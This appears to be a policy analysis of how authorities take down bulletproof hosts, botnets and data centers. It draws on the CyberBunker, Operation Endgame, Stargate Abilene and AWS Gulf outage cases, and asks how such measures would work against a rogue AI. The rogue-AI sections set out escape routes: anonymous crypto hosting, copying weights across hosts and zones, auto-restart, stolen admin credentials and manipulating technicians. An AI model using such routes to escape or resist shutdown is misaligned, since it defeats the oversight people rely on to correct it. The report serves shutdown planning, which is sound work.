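The security company ELLIO runs decoy machines on the internet and records who probes them for weaknesses. Its report *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* says that its researchers expected the probes from THE.Hosting's network to stop on the day of the raid, but the decoys logged 20 attacking addresses from the network that day, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. On May 26, after the raid, the network was still announcing 484 blocks of addresses, up from the 21 that Recorded Future counted in August 2025, during the network's first weeks.

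ThreatCluster's *Dutch Raid Fails to Dent Russian Bulletproof Host* reproduces the opening lines of a report by the security news site Dark Reading, which says that the raid left the provider's core address space intact. Internet addresses belong to whoever holds the block and are not tied to particular machines. If police remove a server, the holder can rent another one in a different building or country, load a backup onto it and announce the same addresses from there. Other networks start sending traffic to the new location within minutes. The customers' websites come back at the same addresses, and hijacked computers that take orders from those addresses continue to receive them.

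ELLIO's figures don't show that the operators rebuilt their systems after the raid. Rebuilding would normally interrupt the probes for at least a few hours, but they continued at their usual rate that day. More likely, the probing machines were somewhere FIOD did not search.

The raid took offline roughly a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen in use over the previous 90 days, and none came back under another network number. ELLIO concluded that the operation had "shrunk, not relocated". But its decoys had seen only about 107 attacking addresses from the network in those 90 days, too few to tell how much of a business with more than 800 seized servers survived. ELLIO thinks at least some of the probing came from a different customer than the pro-Russian group behind the attacks on Danish websites.

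Dutch authorities might have targeted the IP addresses too, since the registry, RIPE NCC, is in Amsterdam and under Dutch law. Recorded Future blames the quick recovery partly on the lack of "meaningful intervention" by the registry. But the registry only keeps records, and the networks that carry the traffic would also have to stop accepting the operator's route announcements. The entry for WorkTitans' network number lists ten neighboring networks, but KrebsOnSecurity found that all its connections ran through MIRhosting. MIRhosting said after the raid that it had suspended service to WorkTitans. The network was still online on May 26, so either the suspension was incomplete or another carrier had begun carrying its traffic. To isolate such a network, a host state has to get an order to every carrier that serves it, and some of them may be abroad.

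MIRhosting denies knowingly supporting any attack. In a statement cited in The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026), the company said it had provided only floor space, power and network connections, through another company's data center, and had no access to what its customer stored or ran. It also said it had received no complaints about the Danish attacks before the press coverage. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026) summarizes a review that MIRhosting published in June of its traffic from October and November 2025. The review found 4,468 abnormal surges, all aimed at addresses on MIRhosting's network and none leaving it.

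Nobody has independently verified those figures, and the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant says it has seen data that suggest otherwise. Even if the figures are right, they don't rule out that a server helped coordinate the attacks. The group accused of the Danish attacks, NoName057(16), relies on volunteers whose own computers flood the target with traffic. A server that only sends those volunteers lists of targets produces very little traffic, so a review that looks for surges would miss it.

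### Disrupting botnets from a distance

Seizing servers doesn't work well against a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have hijacked and control remotely. The hijacked machines belong to thousands of innocent people in many countries. Police instead take over the servers that send the orders and the domain names through which infected computers find those servers. Sometimes they also delete the malicious program from victims' machines.

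That last step needs special legal authority because officers are altering computers whose owners are not suspects. Since 2019, Dutch police have been able to enter a computer remotely and make data on it inaccessible if an investigating judge approves. In the United States, a single warrant can cover infected computers across many court districts. In August 2023, with court approval, the FBI redirected the traffic of Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, to its own servers. Those servers sent each infected computer a program that removed the malware. By that December, somebody was sending out new Qakbot emails.

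Operation Endgame, a campaign by European and North American police forces, has used these methods since 2024. Its latest phase ran from November 9 to 11, 2026, and Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that police and private companies took 235 servers and 257 domain names out of criminal hands. The operation had three targets:

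- Gootloader, which infects people through hacked websites and then installs other malware. Police cleaned 681 of those websites.
- CastleRAT, which lets an attacker control a computer from a distance. It lost 120 servers.
- StealC, which copies passwords from infected computers.

It is too early to know how much of Gootloader and CastleRAT will return. StealC is a better guide because police had already targeted it in June 2026. They removed 326 servers belonging to StealC and two other kinds of malware (The Brussels Times, *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks*, 2026). StealC's operators then adapted their systems and started again (Presse Augsburg, *Operation Endgame*, 2026).

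Officers have watched for new StealC servers since June and the total taken down has reached 102, 80 of them by Dutch police, according to the Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026). Even if all 326 of the June servers had been StealC's, the operators would have put up almost a third as many again in under five months. They may never have had them all running at once, though, since a criminal can replace the same server several times. DanaBot came back with new servers and new cryptocurrency wallets six months after police took it down in May 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* (2025).

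Many of StealC's new servers were at Virtualine, a bulletproof host that Dutch and German police shut down in late October, about two weeks before they moved against StealC. Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* reports that officers took dozens of physical servers from a data center in the province of Limburg. This cut off hundreds of virtual servers and gave police data on more than 3,000 customers. The seized machines show who rented which servers, so a raid on a host can help police with the next botnet case.

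Skeptics of these operations argue that the criminals only move. The security firm Intel 471, which Martin cites, found that raids had pushed customers towards newer hosts run by former resellers, leaving demand intact. The best defense of the police is that operators who move have to find and pay a new host and regain control of their victims, and continuous monitoring lets police make them do it again. Endgame's investigators also claim to have seized or frozen more than €270 million since 2024. But Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* notes that police announced no arrests in November, and people who remain free can rebuild.

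### Would this work against a rogue AI?

A rogue AI could rent machines much as these criminals did. Virtualine advertised on hacker forums and took bitcoin through a payment option called "BTC [NO-AML]", a reference to the money-laundering checks it skipped. An AI system with some cryptocurrency could have become a customer without speaking to anyone. Setting up a front company would be harder, since a Dutch company needs a director, but an AI system could pay a person to be one. It could also rebuild much faster than StealC's operators, because it would not need sleep and might copy itself to a new host in minutes.

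The AI system would be harder to disrupt than a botnet in one respect. Hijacked computers must be able to find a botnet's control servers, so police can target the servers' domain names and addresses. Copies of an AI system that only make outgoing connections don't need a fixed address and could leave messages for one another on any public website. Taking the address space from its host would hinder the system, but it could move to another host and continue.

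The need for AI chips gives the state an advantage. THE.Hosting's customers needed only ordinary servers, which cost a few thousand euros and are available everywhere. A trillion-parameter model needs about 13 H100 chips just to hold its terabyte of weights in memory. In practice that means two eight-chip servers, each of which costs roughly a quarter of a million dollars and draws about ten kilowatts. Accounts of the Dutch raids don't suggest that the seized machines contained such chips.

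The difference grows with the number of copies. Eight hundred ordinary servers draw a few hundred kilowatts, and a small host can house them by renting a small part of someone else's building. Eight hundred eight-chip servers would draw around eight megawatts and need cooling that few small hosts could arrange. But a single copy of the model could fit in one rack, and smaller models run on far less, so a bulletproof host could keep a few copies running.

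Most companies that rent out AI chips are legitimate and would have good reason to help. If an AI company or the police told a major cloud provider that a rogue AI was using a particular account, the provider could probably close it within the hour, without a raid or a year of investigation. Finding the account would be harder. MIRhosting's defense, that it can't see what its customers run, is also true to some extent of honest providers, many of which promise customers privacy. Companies that bought smuggled chips may not cooperate, because they have their own reasons to keep the police away.

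The investigations took a long time partly because the police were collecting evidence for trials and identifying suspects. A government that only wanted the machines off could move sooner. Dutch prosecutors can already order a provider to make data inaccessible if an investigating judge agrees, but they must suspect a serious crime. If an AI system had escaped but so far harmed nobody, it isn't clear what that crime would be. A government might get around this by publishing a list of AI systems that nobody may host, similar to a sanctions list. If it did so slowly, an AI system that reads the news would have as much warning as the Neculiti brothers did in the Stark case.

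Arrests would also achieve less against a rogue AI than against a botnet. Arresting a botnet's operators usually removes the only people able to repair it. A rogue AI could repair itself, so arresting its human helpers would leave it short of money or machines but still running.

An incomplete raid would be more dangerous against a rogue AI. FIOD searched five places in May 2026, but probes from the network continued. If a rogue AI had been running on that network, a single copy in a building FIOD had missed could have begun sending its weights to new hosts while officers were still unplugging the servers in Dronten.

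## What it takes to seize a data center

Dutch police removed servers from buildings that otherwise stayed open. Stopping a large AI system could mean taking over a whole building, as German police did in September 2019 when they raided CyberBunker, a bulletproof host in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach. The site was tiny compared with an AI campus, but its owners had set up the business to keep the state out, so the raid shows how far a determined operator can resist.

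### How police took the CyberBunker

CyberBunker's Dutch founder, whom German court papers call X., had run a similar business in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands since about 2000. After a fire there exposed an ecstasy laboratory, he looked for comparable premises in Germany. According to BGH (2023), the appeal judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a foundation he chaired bought a 13-hectare site from the German government in June 2013, with a bunker that had five underground floors and more than 300 rooms. He paid €450,000, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Government aims to auction off cybersecurity facility to top offerer*.

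The company advertised a "stay online policy, no matter what!" and promised to protect its servers from governments, earthquakes and bombs. Customers did not have to give their names, and they paid more than 90% of the rent in bitcoin. Most of the internet addresses were registered to a Dutch shell company, so police who looked one up found the wrong host. Staff left about 80% of abuse complaints unread. When an official inquiry revealed that one server hosted a drug marketplace, X. destroyed the server's hard disk.

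The police operation took about five years to prepare, according to DW's *Dark web Cyberbunker trial breaks new ground* (2020). On September 26, 2019, more than 600 officers raided the data center, including members of GSG 9, the elite unit of Germany's federal police. DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker* (2019) reports that they got past a fence, surveillance cameras and iron doors, and broke the data center's digital protections. They seized 200 servers and arrested 13 people, seven of whom stayed in custody.

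Force may have mattered less than those numbers suggest. *A quick note on the so called Cyberbunker*, a blog post by gavans, quotes a summary of a 2023 Netflix documentary in which police disclosed that they had placed an undercover gardener and a cleaner at the site. They also lured X. and his staff out of the bunker before the raid. This account is secondhand, but it would explain how the police took a fortified building where several of the suspects lived.

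The Trier Regional Court convicted all eight defendants in December 2021 of belonging to a criminal organization. X. received five years and nine months in prison, six others received terms from two years and four months to four years and three months, and the eighth received a one-year suspended sentence. The court acquitted them of helping with the roughly 244,000 individual crimes that customers had committed through three of the hosted platforms. The defendants knew that customers were breaking the law, but prosecutors could not show that they knew about these particular crimes while assisting them. The BGH upheld the convictions and the acquittals in September 2023.

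Investigators probably spent much of the five years proving what the operators knew. Under German law, a hosting company was not guilty merely because criminals used its machines. The evidence inside the bunker was probably less useful than the police had hoped. Prosecutors opened 227 follow-up cases against customers but dropped most of them because they could not identify the people involved, according to press reports collected in *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021).

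The judgment suggests an easier way to shut the site down, through the upstream provider that connected the bunker to the rest of the internet. CyberBunker ignored the police, but in the few cases where staff switched off a server after repeated complaints, they did so because the provider might otherwise have blocked the whole bunker. An order to that provider could have taken CyberBunker offline without sending police to the site. It would also have warned the group and given X. time to destroy more disks, which is probably why investigators who wanted evidence chose a raid.

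### The Abilene campus

Stargate Abilene in Texas is among the largest AI sites in operation. It is the flagship of Stargate, a data center program that OpenAI runs with Oracle, SoftBank and other partners. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* describes a plan for eight buildings with 1.2 gigawatts of total power capacity and about four million square feet of floor space, roughly 74 times that of the bunker.

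About four of the campus's eight buildings were running in spring 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*, which projected that the finished campus would reach one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counted 1,019,000 in November, so all eight buildings are probably in use now. Several companies share control of them.

| Company | Role at Abilene | What it can stop |
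|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | Built the campus and operates the buildings | Power and cooling to any hall |
| Oracle | Owns the computing hardware | Any server, through its control plane |
| OpenAI | Uses the hardware for its models | Its own models, at Abilene and elsewhere |
| Local electric utility | Delivers power from ERCOT's grid | The grid supply |

Police would also have to be careful about which buildings they entered. Microsoft is adding two buildings next to the OpenAI campus, with 672 megawatts for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). The new buildings should hold 1,481,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, more than the eight existing buildings combined. A warrant for "the Crusoe site in Abilene" would then cover the AI systems of two competing companies.

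The Abilene campus can draw power from both the grid and its own gas generators, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Crusoe energized the first 200 megawatts in September 2025, so at least that part of the campus probably came online too early for SB 6's rule on cut-off equipment to apply. The utility can still disconnect that part, though perhaps without the equipment.

According to Crusoe, 7,000 construction workers came to Abilene every day while the final buildings were going up (w.media, *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*). The finished buildings need far fewer people, probably a few hundred technicians, electricians and guards across all shifts. But construction crews will be working on Microsoft's buildings next door until late 2027, so anyone who wanted to control access would have to deal with them too.

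One network is meant to connect hundreds of thousands of AI chips across all eight buildings on the campus, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe energizes Abilene data center online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 racks*. Public descriptions of the site contain much less detail about the cables that leave it, so an authority that wanted to isolate the campus would need a list of them from Oracle or the telecom carriers.

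### Five steps, from an order to removal

A lawful authority could start with a written order and go further only if the order failed. The times below are estimates for a site like Abilene and assume the authority already has legal grounds to act.

| Step | Who has to cooperate | Time to take effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the operator to stop | OpenAI for one model, Oracle for every machine | Hours to days for the order, then minutes | Restart the programs |
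| Isolate the network | Oracle, or every carrier with a line to the site | Minutes after each carrier acts | Reconnect the lines |
| Remove power | The utility and Crusoe; the gas supplier if Crusoe refuses | Seconds to days | Days or weeks of restarts and repairs |
| Hold the site | Police, and technicians to keep the buildings safe | Hours, after days of planning | Return the keys |
| Seal or remove equipment | Electricians; movers and cooling engineers for removal | A day to seal, weeks or months to remove | Hours to unseal, months to reinstall |

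An order to stop is the least disruptive step because the company shuts down its own programs and can save its work first. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, without hearing the company, if the government shows that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order can last up to 14 days. The government also needs to address the order to the right company. OpenAI can stop a single model and leave the rest of the campus running, while Oracle can turn off the servers but may not know which ones a particular model is using.

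Network isolation takes slightly longer to arrange because every carrier has to act. The campus's internal network stays intact, so even a program spread across all eight buildings would keep running. Isolation interrupts service to customers but breaks nothing else, and reconnecting takes minutes.

Against a rogue AI, the state should still isolate the site before it sends the operator the order. The order may pass through email accounts and management software that the AI can read, while carriers can cut the lines from their own equipment outside the campus. If the alarm is false, OpenAI loses an hour or two of one site's output.

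Cutting power stops both computing and communication. At Abilene, the utility and the operator both have to act, because the gas generators can carry part of the load after the utility cuts grid power. If Crusoe's staff cooperate, they can shut down the generators and halls in an orderly way within an hour or so. If they refuse, the authority has to get the fuel supplier to cut off the gas or send people in.

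Holding the site means controlling who enters and what they do there, which doesn't by itself stop any machine. If police posted four officers at each of the eight buildings and 30 more at the gates, the substation and the gas plant, they would need 62 officers per shift. Covering every hour of the week would take about 300 people, allowing for normal working hours and leave. The CyberBunker raid took twice as many officers, but Abilene would need its 300 for as long as the occupation lasted. That is probably more than the city's entire police force, so state or federal agencies would have to supply most of them.

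The occupiers would also need Crusoe's technicians. A campus with hundreds of megawatts of equipment, liquid cooling and gas turbines is dangerous to people who don't know it. Police can order everyone out, but to keep the buildings intact they have to let some of the staff back in under supervision.

### How long it takes to empty the halls

The labor of removing the equipment depends on the number of racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Oracle began delivering Nvidia GB200 racks to Abilene in June 2025. Each rack has 72 AI chips in 18 servers and draws around 130 kilowatts. Two rough calculations, assuming that the whole campus uses similar racks, give much the same answer:

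- By power, 824 megawatts for computing ÷ 130 kilowatts per rack = about 6,300 racks.
- By chips, 1,019,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 2.5 per chip ÷ 72 chips per rack = about 5,700 racks.

The first figure is higher partly because storage and network equipment also use power. A round 6,000 is close enough, and would mean roughly 100,000 servers, about 500 times as many as police took from CyberBunker.

To remove a rack, workers have to shut it down, disconnect its power, drain or seal its cooling lines and unplug its network cables. If a court will need the machines as evidence, someone also has to record each serial number. A full rack weighs around 1.4 tonnes, so movers need lifting equipment and a clear route to the loading dock. The table compares three guesses about the work of removing a rack with the work of switching one off by hand.

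| Task | Work per rack | Total work | Time for 300 workers on ten-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off by hand | 1 person-minute | 100 person-hours | 20 minutes, plus walking |
| Remove quickly, as scrap | 6 person-hours | 36,000 person-hours | 12 days |
| Remove with normal care | 16 person-hours | 96,000 person-hours | 32 days |
| Remove and document as evidence | 48 person-hours | 288,000 person-hours | 14 weeks |

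On the middle estimate, removing the equipment takes almost a thousand times as much work as switching it off. The movers would also need about 500 truckloads and a secure warehouse at the destination. The assumption of 300 workers may be optimistic, since narrow aisles and a limited number of loading docks would keep many of them waiting.

There are also faster methods than switching servers off by hand. Oracle's software can shut down thousands of servers at once, and Crusoe's electricians can disconnect a whole hall at its switchboard. After that, the government only has to make sure that nobody turns the power back on. Electricians already lock breakers in the off position during repairs so that a colleague can't restore power by mistake. Police could put their own lock on the same breaker and seal the door.

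### Disabling and confiscating

Disabling the machines stops them from running but leaves them with their owner. Confiscation transfers ownership to the state and normally requires a court ruling. Four years after the German police raid, the courts had still not decided who would keep much of the equipment.

The prosecutors had asked the Trier court to confiscate a long list of computers, phones and parts. The court refused because the list described many items too vaguely to tell them apart, nobody could connect each item to a particular crime, and nobody had established who owned them. In 2023 the BGH rejected all three reasons and sent the question back for a new hearing. It held that the trial court had to identify the items itself, and that no link between a machine and a customer's crime was necessary because the whole data center had served the criminal organization. It also held that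 an unknown owner does not rule out confiscation when the state takes dangerous objects to protect the public.

Abilene would be easier for a court in some respects, because Oracle's ownership of the hardware is on record and every rack has a serial number. But a court would have less reason to seize it than it had with CyberBunker, which X. built to serve criminals. Oracle would usually be an innocent owner whose customer had lost control of a program. American forfeiture law generally protects owners who didn't know about the illegal use of their property, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

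Locking the breakers would cost the companies a lot even if the government confiscated nothing. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's 672-megawatt expansion will cost $25.5 billion. At the same price per megawatt, the computing capacity at the existing campus would cost about $31 billion. If that investment loses its value evenly over five years, each month of lockout would cost the companies roughly half a billion dollars, and they would sue the government long before the first month ended.

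Removing the machines can cost less than guarding them if the authority expects to keep them off for good. Guarding the site with 300 officers, at $100,000 a year each, would cost about $2.5 million a month. Removal with normal care would cost nearly $10 million in wages at $100 an hour, so guarding would cost more after about four months. Removal also makes sense if the operator is a criminal who would restart the machines as soon as the police left. For an American company that has obeyed the order, a lock and regular inspections would keep the machines off with far less damage.

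The German authorities have since had to find a use for the bunker. The Trier court confiscated the land from the foundation that owned it, and Aussiedlerbote reports that workers were trying to dry out the bunker and renovate its wiring before an auction.

### Why holding the building is not enough

The mayor of Traben-Trarbach had worked in the bunker as a programmer when it still belonged to the military. After the sale he visited X. twice and told DW he could look behind every door he wanted to. Not much seemed to have changed. Server racks look the same whether they host a drug market or a hospital's records. Police who occupied the Abilene data center would have the same trouble telling which of its 6,000 racks were running the AI system they had come for.

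Encryption makes the contents of seized servers harder to read. Cloud providers normally encrypt the data on their disks and keep the keys in a separate system, which may be in another building. A running server also holds keys in its memory, but they disappear when the power goes off. German police got into CyberBunker's servers, but investigators were still examining the contents a year after the raid.

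At Abilene, the authority would have to choose between stopping a rogue AI quickly and preserving evidence of what it had been doing. The chips there hold about 75 petabytes in working memory. Copying that at a terabyte a second would take nearly a day, and the system would have to keep running throughout. A government worried about an ongoing attack would cut the power and lose the data in memory. It could still learn a good deal from logs on the disks if the companies handed over the encryption keys.

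Occupying a data center also does not cut off its remote administrators. For a time after CyberBunker's move to Germany, its servers stayed in the Netherlands while X. and his staff managed them from the bunker. Police who raided the Dutch premises then would have found the servers but none of the people in charge, who could have erased the data over the network. Oracle's engineers can likewise control servers in Abilene from other cities. If police hold the halls but leave the network connected, anyone with the right credentials, including a rogue AI that has stolen an administrator's password, can keep the machines working, move programs between them or delete files.

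Cutting the network closes this gap, but it also locks out the engineers who want to help. Some of them would have to travel to Abilene and work on site. An emergency plan should therefore name these engineers and keep their credentials ready, so that the authority doesn't lose time identifying them before they can fly in from California.

Police at Abilene also couldn't reach copies of a model that run elsewhere. Epoch AI reports that every Stargate site will serve OpenAI, so OpenAI will very likely keep the same model in several places. An order to OpenAI can cover every site it uses, while police have to take buildings one at a time.

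A raid on one building can achieve little against a customer that keeps moving. Fraudsters, a criminal forum that CyberBunker hosted, ran from March 2016 to February 2018, and its operators changed hosting companies regularly, sometimes every day, to hide what they were doing. By the dates in the judgment, the forum spent about 150 days in the bunker, so police who raided it on a random day in that period would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding the forum there. An AI system with copies at several hosts could evade a raid even more easily, because it wouldn't have to leave one host to appear at another.

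### If the operator or the AI system resists

CyberBunker's operators resisted for six years, mostly by hiding. They gave the police false answers, disguised their addresses and let people believe the servers were still in the Netherlands. Once the police had located the servers and gathered the evidence they wanted, five underground floors and iron doors didn't protect the business. It needed electricity and an internet provider like any other. If the documentary is right, it also needed people to garden and clean, and the police used those jobs to get inside.

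An American AI company would resist in court rather than by force, because its executives have homes, bank accounts and shareholders in the country. Its lawyers would ask a judge to suspend the order, and the argument could last days or weeks. The challenge protects the company and its customers when the government is wrong, but the system would probably keep running while the judge decided. An authority could ask the court to keep the network isolated in the meantime, since a judge may accept a reversible measure more readily than a shutdown.

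A rogue AI could resist by ignoring commands to stop, restarting itself on other servers, or interfering with the software that runs the doors and cooling. It could also manipulate people, for example by persuading technicians that the order was fake. None of this would let it hold a building against the police, because large breakers have manual controls, emergency exits have to open without computer authorization, and fire services commonly have keys to the sites they protect. Officers should still confirm instructions through a channel the AI can't access, such as a messenger with a signed document.

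Staff, fuel and spare parts all come from outside a data center, as people who expect a government to win such a contest usually point out, but losing them would take effect at very different speeds. A campus that depends on a gas pipeline would be affected within hours or days of losing its fuel. A lack of spare parts would take effect slowly. If 5% of the roughly 100,000 servers failed each year, the campus would lose about 14 a day, or less than half a percent in a month, which would hardly affect a program that can work around failed machines. Larger faults, such as a broken pump or a cooling leak, would shut down whole halls, and without technicians those might pile up over several weeks.

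If an authority tried to stop a rogue AI by withholding repairs, the AI would still have weeks of computing. Technicians who walk out also can't open the breakers to cut the power. The authority would do better to keep a few cooperative technicians at work than to wait for the machines to fail.

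## What shutting down shared cloud sites does to everyone else

Occupying the Abilene campus would mainly harm OpenAI and its users, because OpenAI uses nearly all of the existing buildings. An ordinary cloud site serves thousands of customers from the same halls, including banks, hospitals and government offices, and a government that closed the site to stop one AI system would cut them off too. No government is known to have done this to a large cloud provider. The best evidence of what would happen comes from Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 and from a fire at a South Korean government data center in September 2025.

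### How cloud providers prepare to lose a building

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reports that the zones are physically separate but lie within 100 kilometers of one another. They are far enough apart that a fire or flood rarely reaches two of them, but close enough to keep copies of a database synchronized, because a signal can cross 100 kilometers of fiber and return in about a millisecond.

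AWS's DynamoDB database keeps three copies of each record in different zones and accepts a change once two of them have stored it. If one zone fails, the other two copies are enough to establish the record's current value. If two fail, there is no way to tell from the remaining copy whether it is missing a change, so the database stops accepting new ones. A system that needs a majority of *n* copies can lose at most (*n* − 1)/2 of them, such as one of three or two of five.

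Customers also have to pay for spare machines. A company that needs 12 servers at its busiest hour can survive the loss of any one zone by renting six in each of three zones, or 18 in total. To survive the loss of two zones, it would need 12 in each, or 36 in total. Few customers pay for three times the servers they need to guard against an event that looks so unlikely. If each zone were down for nine hours a year and the failures were unrelated, two of the three would be down together for only about a minute and a half a year. That estimate doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the targets, because the failures are then related.

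Cloud customers can also set their accounts to replace failed machines automatically. If a government cut power to one zone to stop a rogue AI, this feature might restart the AI in another zone within minutes.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute as saying that the strikes were the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The strikes followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed that it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there, and AWS declined to comment. The AWS status log (2026) is the best record of what failed and when.

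| Local date | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, about 4:30 p.m. | Objects hit the first zone, and firefighters cut its power | Working normally |
| March 2, morning | A second zone loses power, and customers can't start new machines anywhere in the region | One zone loses power |
| March 24 to April 1 | Two of the three zones remain impaired | A second zone fails, and the region stops working |
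| April 30 | AWS expects restoration to take several months | AWS expects restoration to take several months |
| September 15 | AWS gives up on data held only in the first zone | AWS gives up on data held only in the region |

In the first zone, firefighters cut off power more completely than a Texas grid order could, because they shut down the building's generators as well as its electricity supply while they fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Fire services can generally do this without a court order or the operator's consent, so this may be the fastest legal power a host state has over a data center, but they can use it only when there is a fire or similar danger.

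For most of a day the region worked as Amazon had designed it to. AWS directed requests away from the damaged zone, and customers who ran their applications across several zones were not affected. AWS recommended the two remaining zones to customers who needed to recover at once, but other customers rushed to rent machines there and had to wait longer than usual.

The second zone failed about 17 hours after the first. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls the strikes simultaneous, but AWS's log shows that customers had those 17 hours to leave the region. They had little reason to leave, because AWS had described a "localized power issue" and then "objects that struck the data center", and did not mention drones until about a day and a half after the first impact. Customers who followed the early advice and moved to the second zone lost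 service again the next morning.

Losing two zones disrupted AWS services across the region. S3, which stores customers' files, can withstand the loss of one zone, but with two impaired it failed on a large share of requests to save or read files. DynamoDB, AWS's database service, also had high error rates. Customers could no longer start machines anywhere in the region, including in the undamaged third zone. The AWS console, the website where customers manage their machines, also broke down while they needed it to move their work elsewhere.

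AWS restored some service through software alone. By March 3 the console was working again, with errors on some pages, and customers could retrieve files they had saved after the strikes. They still couldn't retrieve many older files because those depended on the damaged buildings.

### Who lost service in the Gulf

Companies that had no part in the war reported disruptions, according to Tom's Hardware. They included the banks Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and the ride and delivery app Careem. Still, Chan describes the disruption as local and limited compared with earlier AWS software faults, some of which caused outages worldwide.

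Other companies rent AWS machines to serve their own customers. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, lost its whole UAE region and still had the incident open on May 21, according to its *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026). Red Hat, a business software company, told customers on March 2 to restore their systems from backups in another region, "ideally in Europe" (*AWS Outage*, 2026). People who bought these companies' services may not have known that the services depended on an Amazon building in the Emirates.

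How much a customer lost depended on where else it had copies. MongoDB, which sells a database service that runs on AWS, told customers with databases in several regions to expect little or no effect (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). Databases that ran only in the UAE could go down entirely. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its service was fully back, according to *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

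AWS widened its advice as the damage became clearer. At first it suggested using other zones, then other regions, preferably in Europe. By the evening of March 2 it was recommending that customers with workloads anywhere in the Middle East back up their data and consider moving those workloads out of the region. TeleGeography points out that customers were responsible for their own remote backups.

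Customers in Bahrain had about three weeks to act on this advice. AWS dates the failure of the second Bahrain zone to April, but its customers saw trouble earlier. The networking company Alkira reported problems there on March 24 (*Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region*, 2026), and MongoDB reported on March 26 that its customers could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain. By April 1, MongoDB had no way to recover data stored only there. Most customers had left by then, according to AWS, but those who stayed lost any data they had not copied elsewhere.

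### Why the repairs took so long

The strikes may have wrecked few computers. According to an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider and summarized by Centrum.cz, 14 racks of rented servers were out of action at the worst-hit building in Dubai, and another five were affected. Even if that was an early count, it is a tiny number for a cloud zone. The document also describes serious structural damage, water from the firefighting and a cooling system failure, which would keep even undamaged servers from running.

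The war kept interrupting the repairs. Centrum.cz reports new drone activity around the Bahrain sites on March 24 and a fire there on April 1. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to bring in.

On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain. It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised an update there within months, but said it would have no more news on Bahrain until early 2027. In mid-November the log still had no newer entry for either region and listed more than 120 UAE services as disrupted, including Bedrock, which AWS customers use to access AI models.

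A controlled shutdown ordered by a government would not soak the servers or break the cooling plant, so it would not cause the months of repair and lost data seen in the Gulf. But the immediate effects would be much the same, because S3, DynamoDB and the console would fail whatever had stopped the two zones.

### What a partial shutdown leaves running

Machines already running in the third UAE zone kept going after the other two failed. A database spread over three zones, such as a bank's, stops accepting changes when it loses two, because its copies must agree with one another. A rogue AI's copies don't need to agree, since each running copy has the complete weights in its chips' memory and can work alone. An AI system with a copy in each zone therefore stops only when it loses all three.

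Cutting power to two of the three zones would be one of the worst choices a government could make, because it would stop most of the banks and leave the rogue AI with a working copy of itself. The shutdown would probably prevent that copy from renting new machines in the region, as the Gulf failure did for everyone, but it would not stop the copy from sending its weights to another country.

The copy would still need AI chips, which are in short supply, wherever it went. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, says in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is.

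### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computers for government ministries. On September 26, 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion backup batteries out of a server room at its Daejeon data center when a fire broke out. The fire burned 384 batteries and took firefighters about 22 hours to put out.

The interior ministry first reported that 647 government systems had stopped. The fire destroyed 96 of them, and staff switched off the other 551 to keep the machines from overheating after the cooling failed. The government owned and ran the building, but its inventory software had also gone down, so it could not count the systems accurately. Almost two weeks later, after recovering the software, the ministry raised the total to 709.

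The outage stopped several systems that people rely on every day, including the main website for official documents, identity cards on mobile phones, and the post office's banking and parcel services. It came just before Chuseok, a holiday when Koreans send many parcels.

Most of the permanent loss was in G-Drive, which stored officials' working files. It held 858 terabytes for about 125,000 people and had no backup outside the building. The ministry said the system's large capacity and slow storage had made an external backup impractical. Documents that officials had submitted for formal approval survived in a separate system, but many drafts, notes and collections of evidence were lost. The Ministry of Personnel Management lost the most because it had told its staff to keep all their work on G-Drive.

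By October 9, the government had restored 193 of the 709 systems, or 27%. It reported restoring the last ones at the end of December, about three months after the fire. Many of the systems that took a long time to restore had not burned, but technicians had to clean soot from machines on other floors, restore the power and cooling, and then wait for other systems that the affected systems depended on.

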